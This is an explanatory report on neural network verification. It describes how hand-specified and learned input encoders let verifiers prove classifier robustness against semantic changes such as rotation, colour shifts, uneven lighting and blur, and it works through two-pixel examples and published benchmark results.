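# Encoding semantic input changes for neural network verification: hand-specified and learned encoders

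## What a verifier takes as input and where an encoder fits

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to check how trained neural networks behave. A neural network is a function built from many simple numerical steps, whose constants are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Ordinary testing runs the network on one input at a time, while a verifier takes a whole set of inputs, usually an infinite one. The verifier either proves that the network behaves correctly on every input in the set, finds an input on which it fails, or gives up. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) names vehicle control, avionics and medical diagnosis as areas where testing single inputs is not enough.

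The usual notation for a verifier's set of inputs makes it easy to write "every pixel may change by up to two per cent", but not "the camera may turn by up to five degrees", which is much closer to what happens to a real camera. An input encoder is a function, placed in front of the network, that turns a few parameters such as an angle into a complete image, so that the verifier can work with a range of angles.

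### The verification question

A verifier takes a network f, a set of inputs X, and a required property ψ of the output, and checks whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. In practice, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in X for which the property fails. Showing that no counterexample exists proves that the property holds for every x in X.

Suppose f classifies images of handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. It outputs a score for each of the ten digits, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. If f correctly classifies an image of a 7 and we let every pixel change by up to 0.02 in either direction, the set X is a box with one range per pixel, and ψ is the condition that the score for 7 stays above the other nine. Researchers call this property local robustness.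 *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines it for any set of allowed changes to an image, so the set of changed images, called the perturbation set, need not be a box.

VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, has variables for the network's inputs and outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that defines the input box with a lower and an upper bound for each input, then states a single inequality between two outputs. The network is stored in a separate file.

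### Why the input set is linear

A box is the simplest kind of polytope, a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, each requiring a weighted sum of the inputs to be at most a constant. Verifiers have traditionally taken X as a polytope because of how the networks compute.

Most networks that people verify are ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). This function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so it is linear on each side of zero. Once we fix which side every ReLU's input is on, the whole network is a linear function. If the input constraints are also linear, looking for a counterexample becomes a linear program, which standard software solves exactly and fast. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes the usual argument in the field as guessing the pattern of the ReLUs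 and the constraint that fails, then solving a linear program. This argument doesn't work for a curved input set, because the last step is no longer a linear program. The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) accordingly accepts new kinds of image change only if the changed images form a union of polytopes.

Guessing the right activation pattern is hard because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Even the collision-avoidance networks that serve as a standard benchmark, which are tiny by current standards, have 300 neurons. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical verifiers therefore avoid checking the patterns one by one for as long as they can.

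### Relaxing and splitting

Linear relaxation is the main way of avoiding it. If the input z to a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at least λz, for any slope λ from 0 to 1, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line joining its two end points. Replacing each such ReLU in the network with these two lines gives a pair of linear functions of the original input that enclose the output. The smallest value of a linear function over a box can be found without search. If the smallest value of the lower bound on the correct class's lead is positive, the property holds.

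A method that needs less computation passes only a range of values from layer to layer, but those ranges can be too wide, as an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. Ranges alone put y₁ and y₂ each between −2 and 2 and their sum between −4 and 4, twice the true width, because they leave out the shared dependence of y₁ and y₂ on x₁ and x₂, which linear bounds keep.

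Linear bounds are still too wide for networks with ReLUs, because the region between the two lines contains values that the ReLU never produces. A proof can therefore fail even when the property holds. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, call a counterexample spurious if it exists in the relaxed problem but not in the real network.

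Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. The verifier either picks a ReLU and treats the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately, or halves one of the input ranges (input splitting). In each piece, l and u are closer together, so the enclosing lines fit better. If the verifier still can't prove a piece, it splits that piece again. This combination of linear bounds with branch and bound is the state of the art. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in the main track of the field's 2026 competition, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems within the time limits (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

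A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. Linear relaxation alone is sound but incomplete, and adding branch and bound makes it complete. Only soundness is essential to users, but real verifiers are less sound than the theory suggests. Roy and colleagues point out that many solvers model a network in real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The organisers of the 2026 competition counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

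### Moving the change into the network

The languages for input sets cannot express rotation. VNN-LIB 2.0, for example, has addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, but no sine or cosine. However, a formula can also be put in the network.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, set out the step for image classifiers. They write the changed version of a fixed image x as g(p), where g is the input encoder and p is a short list of parameters, such as a single angle. The verifier then checks the composed network f(g(p)), which maps the parameters to class scores, over a small box of parameters. This is equivalent to checking whether the classifier f gives the right answer on every changed image, but the input set is now a box in one or two dimensions, and everything non-linear about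 the change is in extra layers at the front of the network.

A two-pixel image is enough to show the gain. Its left pixel is 0.2 and its right pixel is 0.6, and the classifier outputs "right" whenever the right pixel is brighter. A lighting change adds the same amount p to both pixels, where p can be from −0.3 to 0.3, and values below zero become zero.

A box encoding lets the left pixel range from 0 to 0.5 and the right pixel range independently from 0.3 to 0.9. The classifier gets the worst corner wrong, where the left pixel is 0.5 and the right pixel is 0.3, so the proof fails. No shift in lighting produces that corner. An input like this, which is in the encoded set but which the real change cannot produce, is called a surplus input.

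With the encoder in front, the lead of the right pixel is (0.6 + p) − ReLU(0.2 + p). The ReLU's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, so the upper line of the relaxation is (5/6)(p + 0.3). Replacing the ReLU with this line gives a lower bound on the lead of 0.35 + p/6, which is at least 0.3 over the permitted range of p. One pass of linear relaxation therefore proves the property without splitting.

The loss in the pixel box is the one from the example with y₁ and y₂: separate ranges drop the fact that both pixels follow the same p. (Extra linear inequalities could restore much of it in so simple a case. For a rotation they cannot, because the relaxation fills in the convex hull of the rotated images, everything that lies between them.)

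Having few parameters also makes input splitting practical. Halving a single range of angles gives two pieces, whereas halving every range of a 784-pixel box gives 2⁷⁸⁴. Two benchmarks from the 2026 competition differ widely in the number of inputs they give the verifier. In one, an image generator feeds an aircraft taxiing controller, and the verifier receives four input numbers. In the other, MetaRoom, a camera moves along one axis or turns about one. The benchmark gives the resulting images as lower and upper bounds on pixels, so the verifier receives 5,376 ranges for what is physically one parameter.

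Mohapatra and colleagues require only that each operation in g have linear upper and lower bounds; g need not be continuous. Any verifier that uses linear relaxation can then take the composed network without modification. The same approach is used outside vision. The designers of a power-grid benchmark in the competition put their sine and cosine formulas into the network because the specification format did not support them.

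Roy and colleagues object to merging models before verification because the verifier then checks a different file from the one that runs in the product. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB lets a query declare several networks and relate them to one another, so the encoder and classifier can stay in separate files.

### Why many tests do not add up to a proof

With the problem reduced to a single angle, one alternative to using a verifier is to test many angles. Testing amounts to a proof when a change allows only finitely many results and all of them are checked. Shifting an image by whole pixels and covering part of it with a square patch are changes of this kind. Mohapatra and colleagues checked every result for them, in under a second and a half on average for each of their networks.

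An angle is a real number, so no finite list of tests can cover every angle in a range. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of testing from 0 to 90 degrees in a million steps of 0.00009 degrees each. A classifier that is right at 30 and 30.00009 degrees may still misclassify the input at an angle in between, and a finer grid only makes these gaps narrower and more numerous.

Tests cannot be used to determine how likely a failure is in so narrow a gap. One entrant in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, samples the input set and searches around the most extreme outputs it finds, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". A verifier instead takes the whole interval from 30 to 30.00009 degrees as its input set and computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead that holds at every angle inside. If the bound is positive there and on every other piece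 of the range, the network classifies every angle in the range correctly. Tests are still useful for refuting the property, since a single failing angle is enough.

### Two ways to obtain g

Some changes have a formula. For brightness and contrast, Mohapatra and colleagues multiply each pixel x by 1 + c, add b, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Since the image is fixed, (1 + c)x + b is linear in b and c. Clipping a value z gives ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so the encoder amounts to one additional ReLU layer that reproduces the formula exactly. An encoder that a person derives from a formula like this is called hand-specified.

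The other route is to train g on data, which gives a learned encoder. Wu and colleagues give the example of snow on a street sign, for which nobody has a formula. They use a generator, a network that produces an image from a short vector of numbers called the latent code. Their generator is part of a conditional autoencoder and also receives the clean image, so different latent codes yield different versions of that image. They place the generator in front of the classifier and verify the composed network over all codes within a distance δ of a centre. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) argue for going beyond formulas because analytically defined transformations do not capture changes of pose, viewpoint and occlusion, which are common in real scenes.

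What a proof guarantees depends on whether the encoder is hand-specified or learned. A hand-specified brightness encoder covers exactly the set of images its formula defines, while a learned snow encoder covers whatever its generator produces. Wu and colleagues concede that the guarantee for snow is only as good as the generator. If the verifier finds a counterexample for snow, a person has to check whether the classifier made a real mistake or the image doesn't resemble real snow.

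### Two meanings of "encoder"

The word "encoder" causes confusion in this literature because its older meaning is the reverse of the one used here. In machine-learning papers, the encoder is the half of an autoencoder that compresses an image into a few numbers, called a latent code. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that code. This report calls the compressing half a latent encoder. An input encoder turns a few numbers into an image, so the decoder of an autoencoder can serve as an input encoder.

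*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses both an encoder and a generator. The encoder maps a photograph of a face to the face's angle. Only the generator serves as g, because it takes a photograph and an angle and produces the same face turned by that angle.

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020), the latent encoder runs before verification. It converts a picture of a head and its mirror image into two latent codes. The straight line between the codes is the input set, and the verifier analyses the decoder followed by the classifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses another term, "embedding function", for a function in front of the network that turns the objects of a problem into the vectors the network accepts.

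## What an encoder can describe that linear constraints cannot

An image of 784 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Turning the camera or brightening a lamp moves the point, and a change with one parameter moves it along a curve.

One of the simplest changes, adding the same amount to every pixel, moves the point along a straight line until some pixel reaches black or white. Linear constraints describe this path exactly, because a straight segment is a polytope. Rotation moves the point along a curve. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) rotate an image of only four pixels clockwise by 90 degrees three times and plot its first two pixel values, and even these positions do not follow a straight line.

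A verifier that accepts only a polytope must replace a bent curve of images with a larger set that contains it. A box requires the least computation. The tightest convex choice is the convex hull, which adds every weighted average of images on the curve. An average of two rotated images looks like a double exposure, which no rotation can produce. General polytopes can fit the hull more closely than a box, but Yuan and colleagues note that the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of variables.

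A complete verifier can't correct a wrong input set. Given a box, it decides whether the property holds throughout the box, and its counterexample may be an image that the change never produces. The box closely matches the images the change can produce only when the parameter's range is small. In MetaRoom, the competition benchmark that turns camera motion into pixel ranges, Ladner and colleagues list motions as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

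### The sets a ReLU encoder produces

An encoder made of weighted sums and ReLUs maps a box of parameters to a finite union of polytopes. The parameters that produce a given pattern of active and inactive ReLUs satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a polytope. The encoder is linear on that polytope, so it maps it to a polytope. The union is finite because there are finitely many patterns.

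The union need not be convex, and its pieces can differ in dimension. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which one weighted-sum layer and two ReLUs map a square to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend its legs to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The point (1, 1) is outside this set but in its convex hull, because it is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

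Linear constraints can also describe such a union if the query language has an "or", as the competition's format does, but the query can become very long. With a brightness encoder for a 28-by-28 image, each pixel can reach black at one value of the parameter and white at another. That allows up to 1,568 bends and so 1,569 straight pieces, each of which would need its own case in the query. The encoder needs only two ReLUs per pixel. If a curve is smooth rather than made of straight pieces, no finite list of cases can describe it exactly.

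### A worked example with two pixels

Let a parameter t run from 0 to 1, and let an image have two pixels, x₁ = t and x₂ = |2t − 1|. As t rises, the first pixel brightens steadily, while the second fades from white to black and then brightens again. In the plane of the two pixel values, the curve is a V with corners at (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). The network under test computes the score

f = 0.4 − x₂ + 2|x₁ − 0.5|,

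and the property is that f stays positive.

On the curve, 2|x₁ − 0.5| equals |2t − 1|, which is x₂, so the last two terms cancel. That leaves f = 0.4 for every t, so the property holds comfortably.

The box around the curve lets both pixels range from 0 to 1. Its worst point is (0.5, 1), where f is 0.4 − 1 + 0 = −0.6, so the proof fails. The convex hull is the triangle between the three corners of the V. The triangle has half the area of the box, but it still contains (0.5, 1), the midpoint of its top edge, so the worst value of f on the hull is also −0.6.

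Now put an encoder in front. The absolute value takes two ReLUs:

x₂ = ReLU(2t − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2t).

The network under test computes its own absolute value the same way, as 2|x₁ − 0.5| = ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x₁). Since x₁ = t, the composed network has one input and four ReLUs, and the input of each ReLU ranges from −1 to 1.

On that range the upper line of the relaxation is (z + 1)/2. The encoder's two ReLUs are therefore at most t and 1 − t, which gives x₂ ≤ 1 whatever t is. The other two ReLUs raise the score, so the verifier needs lower lines for them. With slopes λ and μ between 0 and 1, these add up to (λ − μ)(2t − 1). Altogether,

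f ≥ −0.6 + (λ − μ)(2t − 1).

At t = 0.5 the last term is zero for any choice of slopes, so the best bound over the whole range is −0.6, the same as for the box.

The verifier failed even with the exact input set. The encoder and the network under test both compute |2t − 1|, but with separate ReLUs. The relaxation replaces the first copy with an upper line and the second with a lower line, so the two no longer cancel.

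Splitting the range at t = 0.5 repairs this. On the left half, 2t − 1 is never positive and 1 − 2t is never negative, so all four ReLUs are linear and need no relaxation. Both x₂ and 2|x₁ − 0.5| become 1 − 2t, and

f = 0.4 − (1 − 2t) + (1 − 2t) = 0.4.

The right half works the same way with the signs reversed. The cut doesn't have to be at the bend. If the verifier cuts at 0.4 instead, the left piece again gives 0.4, and the right piece gives about 0.07 with well-chosen slopes, which is enough for a proof.

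The bounds have to be functions of t for two pieces to be enough. With ranges alone, the verifier can use only the fact that x₂ and 2|x₁ − 0.5| are each between 0 and 1 on the left half, and its bound is again −0.6. Four equal pieces raise the bound to −0.1, and eight raise it to 0.15, which is enough for a proof but takes four times as many pieces.

### One pass also certifies the convex hull

The single pass failed for a general reason. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier that uses linear relaxation shows in one pass that a network classifies every image in a set S correctly, then the network also classifies every image in the convex hull of S correctly. "One pass" means that the verifier uses the same linear bounds for all of S.

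The pass yields a linear function of the pixels that lies below the correct class's score and, for each rival class, a linear function that lies above that class's score. These bounds also hold for averages of images in S, because at every layer an average stays within the range for which the verifier built its relaxation. At each image in S, the correct class's lower bound is above every rival's upper bound. The value of a linear function at an average of images is the average of its values at those images, so the lower bound stays above the upper bounds everywhere in the hull.

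Mohapatra and colleagues show two rotated images of a 3 whose pixel-by-pixel average looks like an 8. An ideal classifier labels the average an 8, so by the theorem no single pass can prove that it labels both rotated images a 3. A single pass can prove this only for a classifier that mislabels the average as a 3. In the two-pixel example, (0, 1) and (1, 1) correspond to the two images of a 3, and (0.5, 1) to the 8.

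A tighter relaxation does not solve the problem. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, found that relaxations treating each ReLU separately cannot be exact for some simple functions of several variables, whichever ReLU network represents them. Mao and colleagues then studied the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, which treats all the neurons in a layer jointly. They prove that if a network is split into two parts, the relaxation's lower bound is never higher than the second part's minimum over the convex hull of the first part's outputs. If the encoder is the first part and the network under test is the second, no layer-by-layer relaxation can give a higher lower bound than the network's minimum over the convex hull of the encoded images. Mao and colleagues also show that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that a similar limit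 applies when the relaxation treats several adjacent layers jointly.

In a single pass, an encoder can at most replace the box with the hull. That was enough to prove the property for the lighting change in the earlier example, with pixels at 0.2 and 0.6, because its hull contains no misclassified image. For changes of hue, Mohapatra and colleagues measured large gains before any splitting. If the hull does contain a misclassified image, the encoder still describes the right set, but the verifier cannot take advantage of this until it splits the problem or solves it exactly.

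### Splitting and exact solving

Splitting works because a shorter piece of curve has a smaller hull. Each half of the V is a straight segment, which is its own hull, so no surplus inputs remain. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that cutting the input set into suitable polytopes restores exact bounds for any ReLU network.

Each piece requires a separate run of the verifier. Mohapatra and colleagues found that a few pieces were enough for colour changes, but rotation would have needed about 40,000. They therefore turned to implicit splitting, which takes less computation because the pieces share most of it.

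For composed networks, splitting on a ReLU can work less well than splitting the input. In the two-pixel example, suppose the verifier fixes the encoder's first ReLU as active, which restricts t to the right half, but keeps the old ranges for the other three ReLUs. The bound improves only to −0.1. To reach 0.4, the verifier must also recompute those ranges. If it instead splits the range of t and runs the pass again, it determines whether each of the four ReLUs is active or inactive at once.

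Exact solving is possible whenever the input constraints, the output constraints and the network are all piecewise linear, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. An encoder made of ReLUs keeps the composed network piecewise linear. Four ReLUs have 16 activation patterns in principle, but apart from the single point t = 0.5 only two of them can occur in the example, one for each arm of the V. An exact solver that rules out the rest is left with two linear programs, both with the answer 0.4. (For an input set that is a single line segment, a verifier can even follow the segment exactly through the network.)

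### Networks inside the specification

An encoder describes a set by producing its members, but a network can also describe a set by recognising its members. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) take the second approach in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, for properties such as "the car must slow down when a stop sign is in view". It is almost impossible to write pixel constraints that capture every position, shape and colour of a stop sign, and they remark that anyone who could do so could program a detector directly, without machine learning. They therefore train a second network, which they call a specification network, to detect stop signs, and refer to its output in the property.

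Their language for such properties, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language or NESAL, has formulas in three parts. The precondition constrains the inputs of the networks. The middle part lists the networks and names their inputs and outputs, and the same network may appear more than once. The postcondition constrains inputs and outputs together. Both conditions are formulas of first-order logic over the real numbers without quantifiers, so they can use "and", "or", "not" and "implies", but not "for every" or "there exists". With f as the driving network and s as the stop-sign detector, the example reads

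{x = x′}  a ← f(x) ∧ b ← s(x′)  {b = yes → a = decelerate}.

The precondition requires both networks to receive the same image. The whole formula holds if every image in which a stop sign is detected also produces a command to slow down.

NESAL can express an input encoder as well. If g is the encoder, B a box of parameters and c the correct class, the formula is

{p ∈ B}  x′ ← g(p) ∧ y ← f(x)  {x = x′ → y is class c}.

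The equation that connects the two networks has to go in the postcondition, because a precondition can refer only to inputs. The formula is equivalent to stating the property directly for the composed network f(g(p)).

To check a formula, Xie and colleagues encode it and the networks it refers to as one logical query. Each neuron gets a variable for its output and a constraint that fixes its value. For a ReLU, the constraint introduces a variable z for the weighted sum and requires the output to be 0 if z ≤ 0 and z otherwise. Joining all the neurons' constraints with "and" describes a whole network, and several networks can be combined the same way. The solver then looks for a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy the precondition, all the neuron constraints and the negation of the postcondition. Because several networks are encoded in the same logic as one, the team could build its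 prototype on Marabou, an existing verifier, without substantial changes to its core.

The prototype was tested on 2,200 problems involving handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property required the classifier to output a class whenever a detector for that class gives a positive result. The prototype proved this property for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, it found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out.

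Another property used an autoencoder to keep the search near realistic data, by applying only to images that the autoencoder reproduces with a small error. The counterexamples found under this restriction resembled digits. Without it, they were mostly random noise, and Xie and colleagues could not find one that looked close to the original data.

The weak point is the specification network. If the detector misses a stop sign, the property does not constrain what the car does on that image. A detector that never reports a stop sign makes the property vacuously true, so a proof needs to come with evidence that the detector works. Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data from the network under test, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share errors.

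Recognising the set also makes verification harder than producing it does, because the verifier must search over all the pixels instead of a few parameters. The experiments were therefore small, using networks with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons and traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods of this type cannot scale to high-dimensional inputs and large networks, and cites Marabou's performance as evidence.

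Later languages have made it more routine to use several networks in one query. In VNN-LIB 2.0, linking an encoder to a classifier takes one equation per pixel, and both networks must use the same number type. Roy and colleagues note that keeping networks separate also lets a solver share bounds between two copies of the same network, which it cannot do once the files are merged. In *Vehicle* (2024), users write a property once, in terms of meaningful quantities rather than pixels, together with an embedding function that converts these quantities into network inputs. The compiler is intended to produce one version of the property for training and another for the verifier.

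### Limits

Input splitting requires too many verifier runs long before an encoder has as many parameters as an image has pixels. Splitting each parameter's range into ten pieces takes ten runs for a single angle but 100,000 for five parameters. In one competition benchmark, a generator produces a road scene from five inputs, which are the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers for the surroundings. A verifier that chooses its cuts well needs far fewer runs, but the number still grows exponentially in the worst case. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger ones. A benchmark can have many more inputs than the number that vary. The one based on Wu and colleagues' generator has 792 inputs, but 784 of them are the pixels of a fixed image, so only eight vary.

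The verifier must also support every operation in the encoder. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN handles ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions, while Bright, another verifier, currently supports only ReLU. An encoder that contains a sine therefore works with only some verifiers.

A verifier cannot solve a problem involving a sine or any other smooth curve exactly by listing linear pieces. With linear bounds for the sine, it can still prove a property that holds with some margin, since the bounds get closer as the pieces get shorter. The alternative is to replace the smooth function with a piecewise linear one. For example, eighteen straight pieces of 5 degrees each follow the cosine from 0 to 90 degrees with an error below 0.001. A proof about this approximation applies to the true function only if the verifier allows for the error, for instance by letting each affected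 value vary by that amount, which adds a thin layer of surplus inputs around the curve.

When the approximation is a trained network, its largest error is harder to establish. One competition benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that ReLU is the only non-linear function left. A proof on that benchmark applies to the imitation, and extending it to the drone would require a separate bound on how far the imitation differs from the drone.

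## Hand-specified encoders for colour, lighting and blur

Many colour and lighting changes can be encoded exactly, because their formulas are piecewise linear for a fixed image. Mohapatra and colleagues wrote encoders for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast in their tool Semantify-NN. Each encoder, which they call a semantic perturbation layer, is one layer of ReLUs between two weighted sums.

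Hue, saturation and lightness can describe a pixel's colour in place of its amounts of red, green and blue. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is how colourful the pixel is, and lightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white.

### Hue

Hue normally runs from 0 to 360 degrees. Semantify-NN rescales it to run from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60 degrees, and red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta are at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. As the hue h moves round the wheel, each colour channel rises, stays level and falls in straight lines. With σᵢ short for ReLU(h − i), the three channels of a fully saturated colour are

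R(h) = 1 − σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₄ − σ₅

G(h) = σ₀ − σ₁ − σ₃ + σ₄

B(h) = σ₂ − σ₃ − σ₅ + σ₆

At h = 1.5, the formula gives R = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, G = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and B = 0. This is correct, because h = 1.5 is halfway between yellow (1, 1, 0) and green (0, 1, 0).

For a paler or darker pixel with saturation s and lightness l, each channel is the value above multiplied by d, plus m, where d = (1 − |2l − 1|)s and m = l − d/2. A pixel with h = 1.5, s = 0.8 and l = 0.5 has d = 0.8 and m = 0.1, so its red, green and blue values are (0.5, 0.9, 0.1).

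A hue shift ε replaces h with h + ε and leaves d and m unchanged. Since the image is fixed, h, d and m are constants, and each channel is a piecewise linear function of ε, which the ReLU layer reproduces exactly. If the image could vary too, the encoder would have to multiply two varying quantities, d and R(h + ε), which no ReLU network can do exactly.

The formula is valid only for hues from 0 to 6. Real hues wrap around at red, so 6.5 is the same colour as 0.5, the orange (1, 0.5, 0). The formula instead gives pure red, (1, 0, 0), for every hue above 6 or below 0, so a proof would not cover the real images in which those pixels turn orange or magenta. Large shifts take many pixels outside the range. Mohapatra and colleagues certified an average shift of 2.4 for one traffic-sign classifier, and a shift of that size takes every pixel with a hue above 3.6 past 6. Additional ReLUs solve the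 problem. For instance, adding σ₆ to the green channel makes the formula correct up to 7.

### Saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast

The saturation encoder moves each channel towards or away from the pixel's lightness l. The new red value is l + (R − l)/s × clip(s + ε), where R is now the pixel's original red value, s is its saturation, and clip limits a number to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping takes two ReLUs, and everything else is constant. If the saturation of the pixel (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) falls from 0.8 to 0.4, it becomes (0.5, 0.7, 0.3), and at zero saturation it is grey. If a pixel is already grey, the formula divides zero by zero, so the designer has to add a rule, such as leaving it grey.

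Lightness works similarly, with l′ = l + ε as the new lightness. The new red value is

clip(l′) + (R − l)/(1 − |2l − 1|) × T(l′),

where T is a tent-shaped function that is 0 at black, 1 at l′ = 0.5 and 0 again at white. In ReLUs, T(l′) = ReLU(2l′) − 2 ReLU(2l′ − 1) + ReLU(2l′ − 2). The version printed in the paper is 1 − T(l′), apparently a slip. It gives 0 at l′ = 0.5, which would turn the example pixel grey before any change of lightness.

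The brightness and contrast encoder, clip((1 + c)x + b), is exact too, but some combinations of changes are not. For example, raising the contrast after a hue shift multiplies 1 + c by a channel value that depends on ε, and the product of two parameters is not piecewise linear.

### How large a colour change the verifier can prove

Mohapatra and colleagues measured the largest colour change for which their verifiers could prove that the classification stays the same. They tested classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for German traffic signs on 200 random test images. For each image, they considered only one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier than ruling out all of them.

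They compared the encoder with two baselines that turn the colour change into pixel ranges. The naive baseline allows every pixel the same amount of change, while the weighted baseline gives each pixel its own range. A grid search over the parameter gave an upper bound, the smallest change at which it found a misclassification. The table shows averages for a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons and a traffic-sign network with four layers of 256.

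| Change and network | Naive ranges | Per-pixel ranges | Encoder | Encoder with splitting | Failure found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, CIFAR-10 | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue, traffic signs | 0.01477 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation, CIFAR-10 | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Saturation, traffic signs | 0.00951 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
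| Lightness, CIFAR-10 | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Lightness, traffic signs | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The CIFAR-10 hue bound rises from 0.2 degrees with naive ranges to 1.7 with per-pixel ranges, 21 with the encoder and 58 with splitting. The grid search found failures at 87 degrees on average, so the experiment does not show whether failures occur between 58 and 87 degrees. In the other five rows, the proven bound is at least 90 per cent of the value at which a failure is known.

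The paper lists the encoder's improvement over per-pixel ranges in the first row as "11.39x". This is the relative increase, (0.347 − 0.028)/0.028, whereas the ratio of the two bounds is 12.4. Most entries in the same column for the traffic-sign networks are ratios, so comparing the bounds themselves is safer.

### Changes with finitely many settings

Whole-pixel shifts and square patches need no encoder, because a program can check every changed image. A 28-by-28 image has 784 possible shifts to the right and down, including no shift, and a square patch on it has 7,714 possible combinations of size and position. Mohapatra and colleagues found an average limit on patch width of about 11 pixels for digits, but only about 3 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

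Some filters also have few enough settings to list in full. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) covers filters that replace each pixel with the average, median, minimum or maximum of a square around it. The square's side is a whole number of pixels, so a 28-by-28 image has only 27 possible sizes, from 2 to 28.

Enumeration fails when several changes occur together, because their counts multiply. One shift and one patch give about six million images, and a second patch raises the count to more than 20 billion. If only some of the parameters are continuous, the designer can still run a verifier once for each setting of the discrete ones. For occlusion, *OccRob* (2023) replaces enumeration with constraints for a logical solver. The method is sound and complete, and handles a larger class of occlusions than earlier verifiers.

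### Uneven lighting

A lamp to one side of a scene brightens some pixels more than others. Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, model such changes by multiplying each pixel by a bias field, a factor that varies across the image. They express the multiplication as network operations and extend the verifier VeriNet to check the result.

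A simple bias field models a change in lighting by multiplying the pixel in row i and column j by 1 + a + bi + cj. The pixel's original value is a constant, so its new value is linear in a, b and c. These three parameters are enough to describe a lighting gradient in any direction. Uniform haze is also linear in its density z, because it changes each pixel x to (1 − z)x + zq, where q is the fog colour.

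Bounding each pixel separately ignores the dependence between pixels that share a bias field, and this also affects training. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, trained networks to be provably robust and found that interval bounds were often very loose. Symbolic bounds, which track the bias field's parameters, gave up to 31 per cent higher certified robustness and better accuracy.

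### Blur kernels

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is called the kernel, and applying the same kernel at every position is called a convolution. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) controls the kernel with one parameter z, which ranges from 0 (the unchanged image) to 1 (the full blur).

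For diagonal motion blur with a 3-by-3 kernel, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3, its two neighbours on the diagonal get z/3 each, and the other six weights are zero. If a pixel is 0.9 and those neighbours are 0.3 and 0.6, its new value is 0.9 − 0.3z. At z = 1 this is 0.6, the average of the three. The weights sum to 1 for every z, which preserves the image's brightness.

Every pixel is then a linear function of z, so the encoder is a single linear layer without ReLUs. Two ordinary convolutions of the image give the layer's weights. The blurred images form a line segment, so their convex hull adds no extra inputs. Sharpening uses negative weights, which can push a pixel above 1 or below 0, and the linear layer does not clip these values as saving to an image file would.

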